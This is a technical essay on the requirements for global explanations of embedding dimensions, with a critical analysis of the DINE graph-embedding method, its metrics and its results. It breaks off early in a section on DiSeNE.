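# Decomposability, comprehensibility and sparsity in global explanations of embedding dimensions

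## What is asked of a global explanation of an embedding

An embedding is a learned list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input. The input may be a word, an image, a text, or a node in a graph, which is a network of points connected by edges, such as people connected by friendships. A dimension is one position in the list together with its values over all inputs. If a model gives each of 10,000 words a list of 300 numbers, the embedding has 300 dimensions, each a column of 10,000 values.

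Programs use embeddings mostly by comparing them. The usual score is the dot product, which multiplies two lists position by position and adds up the products:

$$u \cdot v = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_D v_D$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions. A high score counts as similarity and, for two nodes of a graph, as a sign that an edge joins them. Cosine similarity is the same score after scaling each list to length one.

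Training adjusts the numbers until such scores come out right, but it doesn't label the dimensions, so anyone who wants to know what dimension 17 means has to work it out afterwards. A global explanation describes what a dimension means over all inputs. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as a website's suggestion that two particular people might know each other. Belle and Papantonis (2020) warn in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* that local explanations, which approximate a model around one case, do not necessarily hold for its behaviour as a whole. With embeddings, a local method may also report that dimensions 17 and 204 decided the suggestion, which helps only those who already know what those dimensions mean. Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023) make this complaint about earlier methods in *DINE*, a paper on graph embeddings, and ask for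 decomposability, comprehensibility and sparsity in a global explanation.

### Where the requirements come from

Decomposability goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton objects that papers call their models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguishes several meanings of it. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation up to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a decision tree node corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. We can prove that training converges to a unique solution for a linear model, but currently not for a deep network.

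An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree with ten thousand nodes may consist entirely of readable sentences, yet nobody could run it in their head. An embedding of 10,000 words in 300 dimensions is a table of three million numbers, so nobody could simulate it either, and explaining it part by part is about the most one can ask.

Lipton also warns against accepting decomposability blindly. Decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret individually, which disqualifies models with anonymous features. A linear model on top of an embedding fails this requirement because its weights, though readable, apply to dimensions that have no names. Even parts that look intuitive can be fragile, because their apparent meaning can depend on which other parts are in the model. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be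 positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Piaggesi and colleagues take the term "decomposability" from Belle and Papantonis, who restate it as the ability to break a model down into parts and then explain those parts. That survey treats decomposability as a property of the model, and its entry for multi-layer neural networks is "not applicable". Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also treat it as a property of the model, and go further than Lipton by nesting the properties, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. The DINE paper instead requires decomposability of the explanation, so the embedding itself can be opaque, which is a departure from Lipton. A global explanation should refer to single parts of the model and explain them individually,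 which for a node embedding means explaining every dimension separately.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues trace comprehensibility to a postulate of Michalski, an early machine-learning researcher, that the results of computer induction should resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce from the same data, with components that people can grasp as single chunks and put into natural language. They add that comprehensibility is hard to quantify, that researchers usually measure a model's complexity instead, and that whether an explanation is clear depends on its audience. Piaggesi and colleagues say an explanation should relate to meaningful features of the graph or to discernible concepts. They choose communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves. In a protein network, such a group might be a pathway that a biologist knows. Using communities makes the requirement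 measurable, but the measurement depends on the graph's structure and doesn't test whether people understand the explanation.

They define sparsity to mean that an explanation should involve only a minimal set of graph elements sufficient to explain the learned parameters.

### The requirement that the definitions leave out

None of these definitions requires the explanation to be true. For example, one could explain a two-dimensional embedding of a graph with many small communities by picking two of the communities at random and declaring that each dimension represents one of them. This explanation would be worthless, even though each dimension would have its own explanation, which a person who knows the graph could recognise and which would name few nodes. The sparsity definition comes closest to excluding it, by requiring that the chosen elements "sufficiently explain the learned parameters".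 The abstract of the DINE paper also mentions dimensions that "faithfully map" to an understandable substructure, but none of the definitions includes this requirement.

This list omits faithfulness, which is how well an explanation, or the representation it explains, preserves what the original model computes. Earlier lists included it. Belle and Papantonis place fidelity directly after comprehensibility among their criteria for judging explanations, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe an explanation as both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls faithfulness the "non-negotiable" scientific requirement. It lists faithfulness alongside legibility and coverage, where coverage means that an explanation should still work outside the few examples on which somebody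 found it. These requirements are in tension. A faithful account of a network can be too large for anyone to read, and simplifying it can leave out most of what the network does.

An explanation of an embedding can be unfaithful in two ways. It may misdescribe a dimension, or it may describe a dimension that is not in the original model, because many methods first replace the embedding with a more readable one and explain that. The replacement is often the hidden layer of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. DINE and the sparse autoencoders that researchers apply to language models both work this way. Even a good explanation of the new dimensions applies to the original embedding only to the extent that the new one preserves it.

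### Why a single dimension need not mean anything

Decomposability is a more demanding requirement than it looks. An embedding already comes in separate columns, but those columns are largely arbitrary.

Suppose a graph has four nodes in two communities. One edge joins nodes a and b, another joins c and d, and there are no other edges. A natural embedding puts a and b at (1, 0) and c and d at (0, 1), so dimension 1 stands for the first community and dimension 2 for the second. Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees moves a and b to (0.71, 0.71) and c and d to (−0.71, 0.71). The table splits each dot product into the contributions of the two dimensions.

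| Pair of nodes | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| c and d | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| a and c | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |

The scores are unchanged, but each dimension now contributes half of the score for the friendship between a and b and half of the score for the friendship between c and d, so neither dimension represents a single community. Dimension 2 has the same value at all four nodes. Dimension 1 still distinguishes the communities by sign, but it contributes to the friendship scores in both.

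Rotating all the embeddings leaves their dot products unchanged, because a rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$ and hence $(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u^\top R^\top R v = u \cdot v$. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a training objective depends only on similarities or distances between pairs of embeddings, then any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. The theorem covers most objectives in contrastive learning, the family of methods that pull the embeddings of related inputs together and push those of unrelated inputs apart.

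Skip-gram word embeddings allow even more freedom. They use one set of vectors for words as targets and another for words as context, and the model scores only dot products of a target vector with a context vector. Multiplying the target vectors by any invertible matrix $A$ and the context vectors by $A^{-\top}$ therefore leaves the scores unchanged. The derivation in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) gives $K \times K$ degrees of freedom for $K$ dimensions, or 90,000 for a 300-dimensional embedding. Standard tests of word embeddings use cosine similarity, which stays the same under rotation and uniform rescaling but can change under uneven stretching. As *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out, two embeddings that fit the training data equally well can therefore get different test scores, and how they compare depends on an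 arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Recent papers still warn against interpreting individual coordinates. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that the warning also applies to embeddings that feed a prediction layer, and advises interpreting predictive performance and structural relationships rather than specific coordinate values. In *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, Zhao and Li (2026) reach the same conclusion about CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a common space. Any rotation of that space leaves CLIP's cosine scores unchanged, so a single coordinate has no intrinsic meaning.

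These results concern what the objective can distinguish. Some detail of a training procedure could still happen to favour readable axes, and the results do not imply that the data lack structure. The four nodes sit in two tight clusters before and after the rotation, but after it the axes no longer run through the clusters.

### What can fix the axes

Choosing the axes therefore requires a criterion beyond the dot product. Statisticians face the same problem in factor analysis, where any rotation of the raw factors fits the data equally well, so they choose one that gives a simple pattern of large and small values. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) applies one such method, Varimax, to CLIP after testing whether the embeddings have any structure that depends on direction. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes similar work by Park and colleagues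 on word vectors, who searched a family of rotations for one that leaves only a few large values in each row or column. Since a rotation can always be undone, the new embedding holds exactly the same information as the original and so remains faithful to it.

The other route is to build a constraint into the learning, and the four nodes show what different constraints achieve.

By the sparsity criterion, embeddings are better when they have fewer non-zero numbers. Rotating the embeddings from their original position raises the number of non-zero entries from four to eight and the sum of absolute values from 4 to about 5.7. Many methods penalise this sum because it is easier to minimise than the count. Only quarter turns keep the sum at 4, and these just swap the axes or flip their signs. Zhao explains why the effect of rotation depends on the data: most rotations remove zeros when inputs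 tend to use one coordinate at a time, but when inputs always use two coordinates together, there are few zeros to remove, so sparsity does little to determine the axes.

Non-negativity forbids numbers below zero, so it rules out the rotated position, where c and d have −0.71 in dimension 1. Any rotation by less than a quarter turn pushes one of the two clusters below zero. Wang and colleagues give the same example as a 2 × 2 identity matrix. The argument needs nodes that lie exactly on the axes, because points at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) can turn by more than 30 degrees in either direction and stay positive. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that every underlying class has at least one example that belongs to it alone, and Zhao and Li need similar separability conditions before non-negativity fixes the axes up to their order and scale. Non-negativity also limits what an embedding can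 represent, because products of non-negative numbers can never lower a score. Zhao and Li show that non-negative encoders cannot represent negatively correlated patterns of interaction.

Orthogonality requires different dimensions to be uncorrelated or, in the simplest version, the dot product of two columns to be zero. Piaggesi and colleagues rely on it, and argue that orthogonal dimensions are independent and share no latent factor. This does not hold for the four nodes. After the rotation the columns are (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so they are orthogonal, but each still contains both communities. Zhao and Li prove that whitening, a constraint that makes dimensions uncorrelated, fixes the axes up to order and sign if the separate patterns in the data all differ in strength. The example fails this condition because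 its two communities are the same size and therefore equally strong. If the first community had a third member, their strengths would differ, and the rotated columns would have a dot product of 0.5 and no longer be orthogonal. Patterns of nearly equal strength remain difficult in practice, since the number of samples that Zhao and Li require grows with the inverse square of the gap in strength, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed.

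Orthogonality works much better when combined with non-negativity. If all values are non-negative, the dot product of two columns is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can be zero only if no node is active in both. Together, the two constraints therefore prevent dimensions from sharing active nodes, whatever the sizes of the communities. DINE uses both, confining its new dimensions to values between 0 and 1, although it applies orthogonality as a penalty rather than a strict rule.

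### Three quantities under one name

In the constraint above, sparsity meant few non-zero numbers in an embedding. In the definition of Piaggesi and colleagues it meant few graph elements in an explanation. The papers that they cite for that definition are about learning sparse embeddings, which is the other thing. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- Code sparsity: few dimensions are active, that is non-zero, for any one input.
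- Selectivity: a dimension is active for few inputs.
- Explanation sparsity: the explanation of a dimension names few elements of the input data.

Simple bookkeeping ties code sparsity to selectivity. Write the embedding as a table with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. Adding up the non-zero entries row by row must give the same total as adding them up column by column, so

$$\text{inputs} \times \text{average active dimensions per input} = \text{dimensions} \times \text{average active inputs per dimension}.$$

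If a table has 10,000 words, 1,000 dimensions and 50 active dimensions per word, it has 500,000 non-zero entries, so the average dimension is active for 500 words. Each word therefore uses 5 per cent of the dimensions, and the average dimension is active for 5 per cent of the words. These two average proportions are always equal, so a method that reduces the proportion of dimensions active per word makes the dimensions more selective by the same factor, on average.

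The average can hide how unevenly activity is spread across dimensions. If the same 50 dimensions are active for all 10,000 words and the other 950 for none, each word still has 50 active dimensions and the average is still 500 words per dimension, but knowing which dimensions are active does not distinguish any word from another. Milder versions of this occur in real networks. Wang and colleagues report that around 90 per cent of the dimensions in their non-negative image embeddings are zero for any one image. They also report that some dimensions can be dead, meaning inactive on every image, and give an example in which 86 out of 512 are. If both figures held for one network, the 426 live dimensions would each be active for about 12 per cent of the images on average, rather than the 10 per cent calculated over all 512. Zhao lists the average number of active features, the frequency with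 which each feature is active, and the share of dead features as separate measurements for this sort of reason.

No such identity holds for explanation sparsity. A dimension active at 500 nodes of a graph could account for anywhere from zero to all 124,750 possible edges among them, depending on how densely those nodes connect. For words, whoever writes the explanation often decides its length. A list of the top ten words is equally short for a dimension active for 12 words and for one active for 500, but in the second case it omits 490 of them. If those 490 are unrelated to the ten, the list is easy to read but unfaithful.

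## DINE: explaining each dimension of a graph embedding by a subgraph

Piaggesi and colleagues explain each dimension of a graph embedding by the edges it helps to predict, which form the dimension's explanation subgraph. A formula selects these edges and so determines how long the explanation is. The formula works for any embedding that scores edges by dot products. DINE itself is a small neural network that transforms such an embedding so that the new dimensions' subgraphs match communities more closely and contain fewer edges.

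### The utility of a dimension for an edge

Take an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$. Dimension $q$ contributes the product $p_q = u_q v_q$ to their dot product. Piaggesi and colleagues score the edge by the average of these products, and define the utility of dimension $d$ as the average over all $D$ dimensions minus the average without $d$:

$$\mu_d(u,v) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{q} u_q v_q \;-\; \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{q \neq d} u_q v_q$$

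The formula becomes simpler if $m_d$ stands for the mean product of the other dimensions. The first average is then $(p_d + (D-1)\,m_d)/D$, and subtracting $m_d$ leaves

$$\mu_d = \frac{p_d - m_d}{D}.$$

The utility is therefore positive exactly when the dimension's product exceeds the mean of the others. The explanation subgraph of $d$ contains every edge of the graph for which this holds. Here is the calculation for an edge in a three-dimensional embedding:

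| Dimension | Product | Mean of the other two | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

This edge is only in the explanation of dimension 1. Dimension 2 contributes 0.3, a third of the dot product, but its explanation leaves out the edge because 0.3 is not greater than the average contribution of the other two dimensions.

The measure passes a basic test on the four nodes of the previous section, where one edge joins a and b and another joins c and d. Before the rotation, the products for the edge between a and b are 1 in dimension 1 and 0 in dimension 2, so the utilities are 0.5 and −0.5. That edge therefore explains dimension 1, and the edge between c and d explains dimension 2. After the rotation, both products are 0.5 for both edges, so all utilities are zero and both subgraphs are empty, as they should be when the two dimensions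 contribute equally to both edges.

Because the utility is relative, it can also mislead. The utilities of all dimensions for one edge add up to zero, so unless all the products are equal, every edge appears in at least one explanation, including edges that the embedding predicts badly. If the products are −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9, the dot product is −1.5, which does not indicate an edge, but dimension 1 still has a utility of 0.2. With only two dimensions, the utilities are equal and opposite, so the two subgraphs can never share an edge. Piaggesi and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-dimensional embedding of the Karate Club graph, a small friendship network, so the clean split between its two subgraphs would appear whatever the embedding had learned.

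### What the shortcut leaves out of the Shapley value

The utility is a cut-down version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It averages what a player adds over all the groups that the player could join. Here the players are dimensions, and the result $\Delta_S$ of a group $S$ is its average product:

$$\phi_d = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D} \setminus \{d\}} \frac{1}{D}\binom{D-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[\Delta_{S \cup \{d\}} - \Delta_S\right]$$

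The weights give every group size the same total influence. The utility keeps only the term of this sum in which $d$ joins all the other dimensions. Piaggesi and colleagues justify this shortcut by the computation it saves. Computing the utility takes a number of steps proportional to the number of dimensions times the number of edges. Going through all groups multiplies that by $2^{D-1}$, which has 39 digits for 128 dimensions.

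For a score that is a plain average, however, the exact Shapley value does not require going through the groups. When $d$ joins groups of $s$ dimensions, it changes their average by $(p_d - m_d)/(s+1)$ on the whole. When it joins the empty group it adds $p_d$, if an empty group counts as zero. Adding this up over all group sizes gives

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{D}\Big[p_d + (H_D - 1)(p_d - m_d)\Big], \qquad H_D = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{D}.$$

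For the products 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, the Shapley values are 0.325, 0.1 and −0.125. They rank the dimensions in the same order as the utilities, but dimension 2 now has a positive value, so its explanation would also include the edge. With 128 dimensions and non-negative products, a dimension's explanation would include an edge if the dimension's product exceeded about 82 per cent of the mean of the others, whereas the utility requires more than 100 per cent. Explanations built on the Shapley value would therefore be somewhat larger.

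### Scoring comprehensibility and sparsity

To measure comprehensibility, Piaggesi and colleagues compare each explanation subgraph with a list of communities, each given as a set of edges. Precision is the share of the subgraph's edges that belong to the community, and recall is the share of the community's edges that the subgraph contains. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared edges}}{\text{edges in the subgraph} + \text{edges in the community}}.$$

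A dimension's comprehensibility is its best F1 against any community. A score of 1 means that the subgraph and some community coincide.

For sparsity they use Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of edges in the graph. Every edge in a subgraph of $n$ edges carries the same weight, $1/n$, so the entropy is $\log n$ and the score reduces to

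$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\log(\text{edges in the subgraph})}{\log(\text{edges in the graph})}.$$

Lower is better. A single edge scores 0 and the whole graph scores 1. The logarithm makes large differences look small. Citeseer, a citation network, has 3,668 edges. DeepWalk, a standard method that learns node embeddings from random walks through the graph, scores 0.778 there, and DINE brings this down to 0.630. Since $3{,}668^{0.778}$ is about 590 and $3{,}668^{0.630}$ about 176, the typical explanation shrinks by 70 per cent. (These are geometric means, because the published score averages logarithms.)

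The ideal sparsity is above zero. In a synthetic test, Piaggesi and colleagues generated a graph of eight ten-node cliques, which are groups whose members all connect to each other. Each clique has 45 edges, so the eight have 360. Leaving aside any edges between cliques, a dimension that matches one clique perfectly has a sparsity of $\log 45/\log 360$, or about 0.65. The DINE dimensions matched single cliques, whereas most dimensions of an eight-dimensional DeepWalk embedding did not.

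The two scores can also conflict. Suppose that a graph the size of Citeseer contains a community of 100 edges, and compare four possible explanations of a dimension:

| Explanation subgraph | Comprehensibility (higher is better) | Sparsity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edge, from the community | 0.02 | 0 |
| 20 edges, all from the community | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100 edges, 90 of them from the community | 0.90 | 0.56 |
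| 590 edges, including the whole community | 0.29 | 0.78 |

Going from 590 edges to 100 improves both scores. Cutting further improves sparsity but lowers comprehensibility, even when every remaining edge is correct. The verbal definition of sparsity requires a minimal set of elements that is still sufficient, but the entropy score measures only the set's size, so a single edge gets a perfect score.

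On Citeseer, an embedding method can improve both scores by removing the right edges from its subgraphs. The graph's 3,668 edges fall into 35 communities, so a community has at most 105 edges on average, and DeepWalk's typical subgraph of 590 edges is far too big.

### How DINE learns the new dimensions

DINE takes a finished embedding and trains an autoencoder on it. The hidden layer turns a node's old list $\mathbf{v}$ into a new one of $K$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a linear output layer tries to recover the old list:

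$$h(\mathbf{v}) = \sigma(W^{(0)}\mathbf{v} + b^{(0)}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{v}} = W^{(1)}h(\mathbf{v}) + b^{(1)}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input into the required range. Training minimises the sum of three equally weighted terms: the mean squared difference between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}$, an orthogonality loss and a size loss. None of these terms uses a list of communities, so training does not directly optimise for a good match with communities.

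Both additional losses need to know which pairs of nodes a dimension connects. For this purpose Piaggesi and colleagues replace the utility with a simpler quantity, the mask

$$m^*_d(u,v) = \frac{h_d(u)\,h_d(v)}{K}.$$

According to a theorem in the paper, the mask differs from the true utility only by a term of order $1/K^2$, which is negligible when there are many dimensions. The approximation drops the term $m_d/K$, the comparison with the other dimensions. This term is negligible only if the mean product shrinks as dimensions are added, which means that each edge relies on a few dimensions and the rest contribute almost nothing. The proof assumes this, but the assumption fails for an autoencoder whose hidden values are all 0.5. Every product is then 0.25 and every true utility is zero, but the mask is $0.25/K$ for every pair of nodes, however large $K$ is.

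Training moves the hidden values away from that state, and the approximation then becomes good in absolute terms, but it still loses the sign of the utility. Suppose that for some edge, one dimension has a product of 0.6, a second has 0.008 and all the others have 0.01. The second dimension's mask is positive, as masks never fall below zero, but its utility is negative, and the sign of the utility determines whether the edge belongs to that dimension's explanation. Training therefore works on masks that vary continuously, whereas the published scores depend on the sign of the exact utility.

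The orthogonality loss discourages overlap between masks. A separate entry for every pair of nodes would take too much memory, so Piaggesi and colleagues first add up each mask node by node:

$$P_{d,v} = \sum_u m^*_d(u,v) \;\propto\; h_d(v)\sum_u h_d(u)$$

Row $d$ of the matrix $P$ shows how strongly each node takes part in dimension $d$. The products of the rows with one another form the matrix $PP^\top$, and the loss is the mean squared difference between this matrix and the identity matrix, after scaling both to the same norm:

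$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{PP^\top}{\lVert PP^\top\rVert_F},\; \frac{I_K}{\lVert I_K\rVert_F}\right)$$

The size loss is there to prevent empty dimensions. If $\pi_d$ is the share of dimension $d$ in the total of all masks, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{size} = \log K + \sum_d \pi_d \log \pi_d,$$

which is zero when all dimensions have equal shares and $\log K$ when one dimension has everything.

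The four nodes show why DINE uses both losses. With a and b at (1, 0) and c and d at (0, 1), both losses are zero. If all four nodes move to (0.5, 0.5), the two dimensions become identical. The size loss stays at zero because the shares are equal, but the orthogonality loss rises to 0.15. If all four nodes move to (1, 0) instead, the second dimension is empty. The orthogonality loss is again 0.15, and the size loss rises to 0.69.

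Piaggesi and colleagues introduce the size loss to keep the masks from vanishing, but it reaches its minimum only when the masks are all equally large. The same is true of the orthogonality loss, because the diagonal entries of its target are all equal. Communities in real graphs differ in size, so a perfect set of communities would usually incur some loss under both terms.

### Results beside a sparse method

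Piaggesi and colleagues tested DINE on three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), two social networks (Blog and Flickr) and a network of web pages (Wiki). They detected the communities with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for this task. They applied DINE to DeepWalk and GAE, a graph autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the edges.

The paper's numerical tables cover five of the six graphs. On all five, DINE raises DeepWalk's comprehensibility, from 0.42–0.50 to 0.59–0.66, and makes its subgraphs smaller. DINE also raises GAE's comprehensibility on four of these graphs but lowers it from 0.625 to 0.595 on Flickr, which contradicts the paper's summary that GAE with DINE is more interpretable than all the dense embeddings.

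GemSec, a variant of DeepWalk that learns clusters of nodes along with the embedding, does no better than DeepWalk overall. It scores slightly higher on Citeseer, Pubmed and Wiki but lower on Blog and Flickr, and its subgraphs are larger on all five datasets. One likely reason is the rotation problem, since learning clusters does not by itself align the clusters with the axes.

SPINE, an autoencoder designed to make word embeddings sparse, is a harder comparison. DINE and SPINE both start from DeepWalk embeddings here. Piaggesi and colleagues use link prediction to measure whether the embedding is still useful. They remove a tenth of the edges before training and afterwards score them against an equal number of node pairs without an edge. The result is the probability that a random removed edge scores higher than a random one of these pairs, so guessing gives 0.5.

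| | Blog | Wiki | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the graph | 171,743 | 11,592 | 239,738 |
| Louvain communities | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Comprehensibility, DeepWalk | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.469 |
| Comprehensibility, SPINE | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.703 |
| Comprehensibility, DINE | 0.590 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
| Sparsity (lower is better), DeepWalk | 0.840 | 0.796 | 0.874 |
| Sparsity, SPINE | 0.610 | 0.529 | 0.729 |
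| Sparsity, DINE | 0.749 | 0.688 | 0.681 |
| Link prediction, DeepWalk | 0.758 | 0.848 | 0.667 |
| Link prediction, SPINE | 0.673 | 0.816 | 0.632 |
| Link prediction, DINE | 0.747 | 0.905 | 0.759 |

On Wiki, SPINE's explanations are sparser but less comprehensible than DINE's. A typical SPINE subgraph has about 140 edges and a typical DINE subgraph about 625, while a Wiki community has up to 680 on average. Lower comprehensibility is expected when explanations become smaller than the communities they should match. On Flickr, DINE has the smaller subgraphs, with about 4,600 edges against SPINE's 8,400, and the lower comprehensibility. On Blog, SPINE scores better on both sparsity and comprehensibility, so greater sparsity does not always reduce comprehensibility.

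Some of these gaps are unreliable. The figures are averages over five training runs, and SPINE's results often vary considerably between runs. The standard deviation of its comprehensibility on Blog is 0.082, about twice its lead over DINE, and the standard deviation of its sparsity on Flickr is 0.125, more than twice the gap between the two methods. The differences on Wiki are larger than the variation between runs, as are SPINE's leads in sparsity on Blog and comprehensibility on Flickr.

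Piaggesi and colleagues also limited DINE to 128 dimensions, but let SPINE have up to eight times as many dimensions as its input, which had up to 512. A method with more dimensions can divide the graph into smaller pieces, so part of SPINE's advantage in sparsity may come from having more dimensions.

DINE's lead over SPINE is clearer in link prediction. SPINE scores below the original DeepWalk embedding on Blog, Wiki and Flickr, with a loss of 0.085 on Blog, and it loses about 0.05 on Citeseer and 0.06 on Pubmed. DINE stays within 0.011 of DeepWalk on Blog and beats it on Wiki and Flickr. Its largest loss is 0.032, on Pubmed. DINE loses more when it starts from GAE embeddings, with scores falling from 0.869 to 0.820 on Blog and from 0.952 to 0.920 on Citeseer. Piaggesi and colleagues conclude from the citation networks that greater interpretability need not reduce task performance. This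 describes DINE's results with DeepWalk fairly but somewhat overstates its results with GAE.

### What the comprehensibility score measures

The comprehensibility score involves no human judges. It compares the outputs of two algorithms that work from the same edges. Piaggesi and colleagues considered using the information about nodes that comes with many graphs, but they cite criticism of treating such metadata as labels for structure. Their choice avoids that problem, but the labels it produces may mean nothing to a reader. For example, a Louvain community in a citation network is a set of papers that cite each other often, which a researcher might or might not recognise as a topic.

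This matters more because the communities are large. Flickr has 7,575 nodes in nine communities, an average of about 840 each, with up to 26,600 edges per community. A dimension that matched a community perfectly would score 1 for comprehensibility, but its explanation would be a list of thousands of edges, and someone would still have to work out what the community's members have in common.

Louvain also places each node in exactly one community, although people in a social network usually belong to several groups. Piaggesi and colleagues avoided methods that allow overlap because of the computation they require. A dimension that correctly captured a circle of friends spread over two Louvain communities would get a low score. The researchers label each edge with the communities of both its ends, so the edges between two communities form their own group. A dimension can score highly by matching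 such a group, even though it is not a community in the ordinary sense.

### Which dimensions count

The published scores are averages over only the highest-scoring dimensions. To keep out noise from unimportant dimensions, Piaggesi and colleagues rank the dimensions by score and take them from the top until their subgraphs together cover 90 per cent of the edges. This can raise the average considerably. Suppose an embedding has 100 dimensions, of which 20 have an F1 of 0.9 and together cover 90 per cent of the edges, while the other 80 have an F1 of 0.1. Its score would be 0.9 under the 90 per cent rule, but 0.26 if averaged over all dimensions. Decomposability requires an explanation for every dimension, and only a fifth of the dimensions in this embedding would have a good one.

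The rule also makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that both scores improve as embeddings get more dimensions. When the top-ranked dimensions are selected from a larger set, their average score could rise even if the typical dimension were no better.

*Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024), a later paper by three of the same researchers, provides some evidence on the unselected dimensions. It averages comprehensibility over all 128 dimensions and reports 0.496 for DINE on Wiki, against 0.356 for plain DeepWalk. The corresponding figures in the original paper are 0.652 and 0.445. DINE still scores higher than DeepWalk, but the lower figures are not due to the averaging alone, because the later paper also uses a different rule to assign edges to dimensions.

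Because each score has its own ranking, a method's comprehensibility and sparsity may also describe different dimensions. They may even describe different embeddings, since the tables give the best score for each measure across several numbers of dimensions. On Wiki, for example, a subgraph of 140 edges that lies entirely within a community of 680 edges has an F1 of 0.34, but SPINE's average is 0.611. SPINE's small subgraphs may match unusually small communities or groups of edges between communities, or its comprehensible dimensions may not be its sparse ones. The averages do not distinguish between these possibilities, so they do not establish that any single dimension is both comprehensible and sparse.

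DINE's results depend heavily on the choice of settings. Its sparsity on Flickr is 0.372 in the comparison with dense embeddings and 0.681 in the comparison with SPINE, while its comprehensibility is 0.657 in both. For a graph of that size, a sparsity of 0.372 corresponds to about 100 edges per explanation, and 0.681 to about 4,600.

### Correlated dimensions

Piaggesi and colleagues acknowledge that their utility becomes less accurate when dimensions depend strongly on each other. As an extreme example, suppose the products for an edge are 0.6, 0 and 0, which gives dimension 1 a utility of 0.2. If dimension 2 becomes an exact copy of dimension 1, the products are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and both copies have a utility of 0.1 and the same explanation. If dimension 3 becomes a copy as well, all three utilities are zero and the edge disappears from every explanation, although any of the three dimensions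 could predict it alone. The exact Shapley value would give each dimension 0.2.

Correlation can therefore make a dimension appear to have no effect. The orthogonality loss protects DINE from the worst of this, but DeepWalk has no such term, so some of the gap between them may come from the measure rather than the embeddings. The later method's attribution rule compares a dimension's product for one edge with its average over all edges, so copies of a dimension do not cancel each other. In the published version of that paper, Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2025) argue that this rule remains valid under correlation, but that it measures a dimension's marginal rather than exclusive responsibility for an edge.

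### Faithfulness to the original embedding

DINE's reconstruction loss requires that a linear map can recover the original embedding from the new one, but not that two nodes have the same dot product in both. DINE raises DeepWalk's link-prediction result on Flickr from 0.667 to 0.759, which shows that the new embedding scores pairs of nodes differently. This is good for a user who wants an accurate embedding with readable dimensions. But someone who needs to know why an existing DeepWalk model made its suggestions would need the reconstruction error, which the tables do not report, and would have to translate the new dimensions back through the output layer.

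The explanations are also incomplete for the new embedding, because they contain only existing edges with a positive utility. If a dimension gives high scores to pairs of nodes that have no edge between them, those scores don't affect its explanation, although these are the pairs that a recommendation system would suggest. Piaggesi and colleagues leave the analysis of negative utilities to future work. Shakespeare and Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, add that research on dimensions has neglected the distances between nodes, which many recommendation studies use directly.

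## Graph embeddings trained to be explained: DiSeNE and XM

DINE explains a replacement for the original embedding, so its users have to check how much of the original it preserves. Training an embedding to be explainable from the start avoids this problem. DiSeNE (Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Embedding), the successor to DINE by Piaggesi and colleagues, learns such an embedding directly from the graph and, like DINE, explains each dimension by a subgraph. XM ("eXplain eMbedding") instead adds constraints to the training of existing methods and explains dimensions by familiar properties of nodes, such as their number of edges.

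### What DiSeNE requires

In the 2024 preprint, Piaggesi and colleagues replace DINE's three requirements with structural faithfulness, dimensional interpretability and structural disentanglement.

Structural faithfulness means that the embedding captures the graph's connections. Training simulates random walks through the graph, treats nodes that occur close together on a walk as positive pairs, and draws random pairs as negatives. The loss is

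$$\mathcal{L}_{rw} = -\sum_{\text{positive}} \log \sigma\big(h(u)\cdot h(v)\big) \;-\; \sum_{\text{negative}} \log \sigma\big(-h(u)\cdot h(v)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

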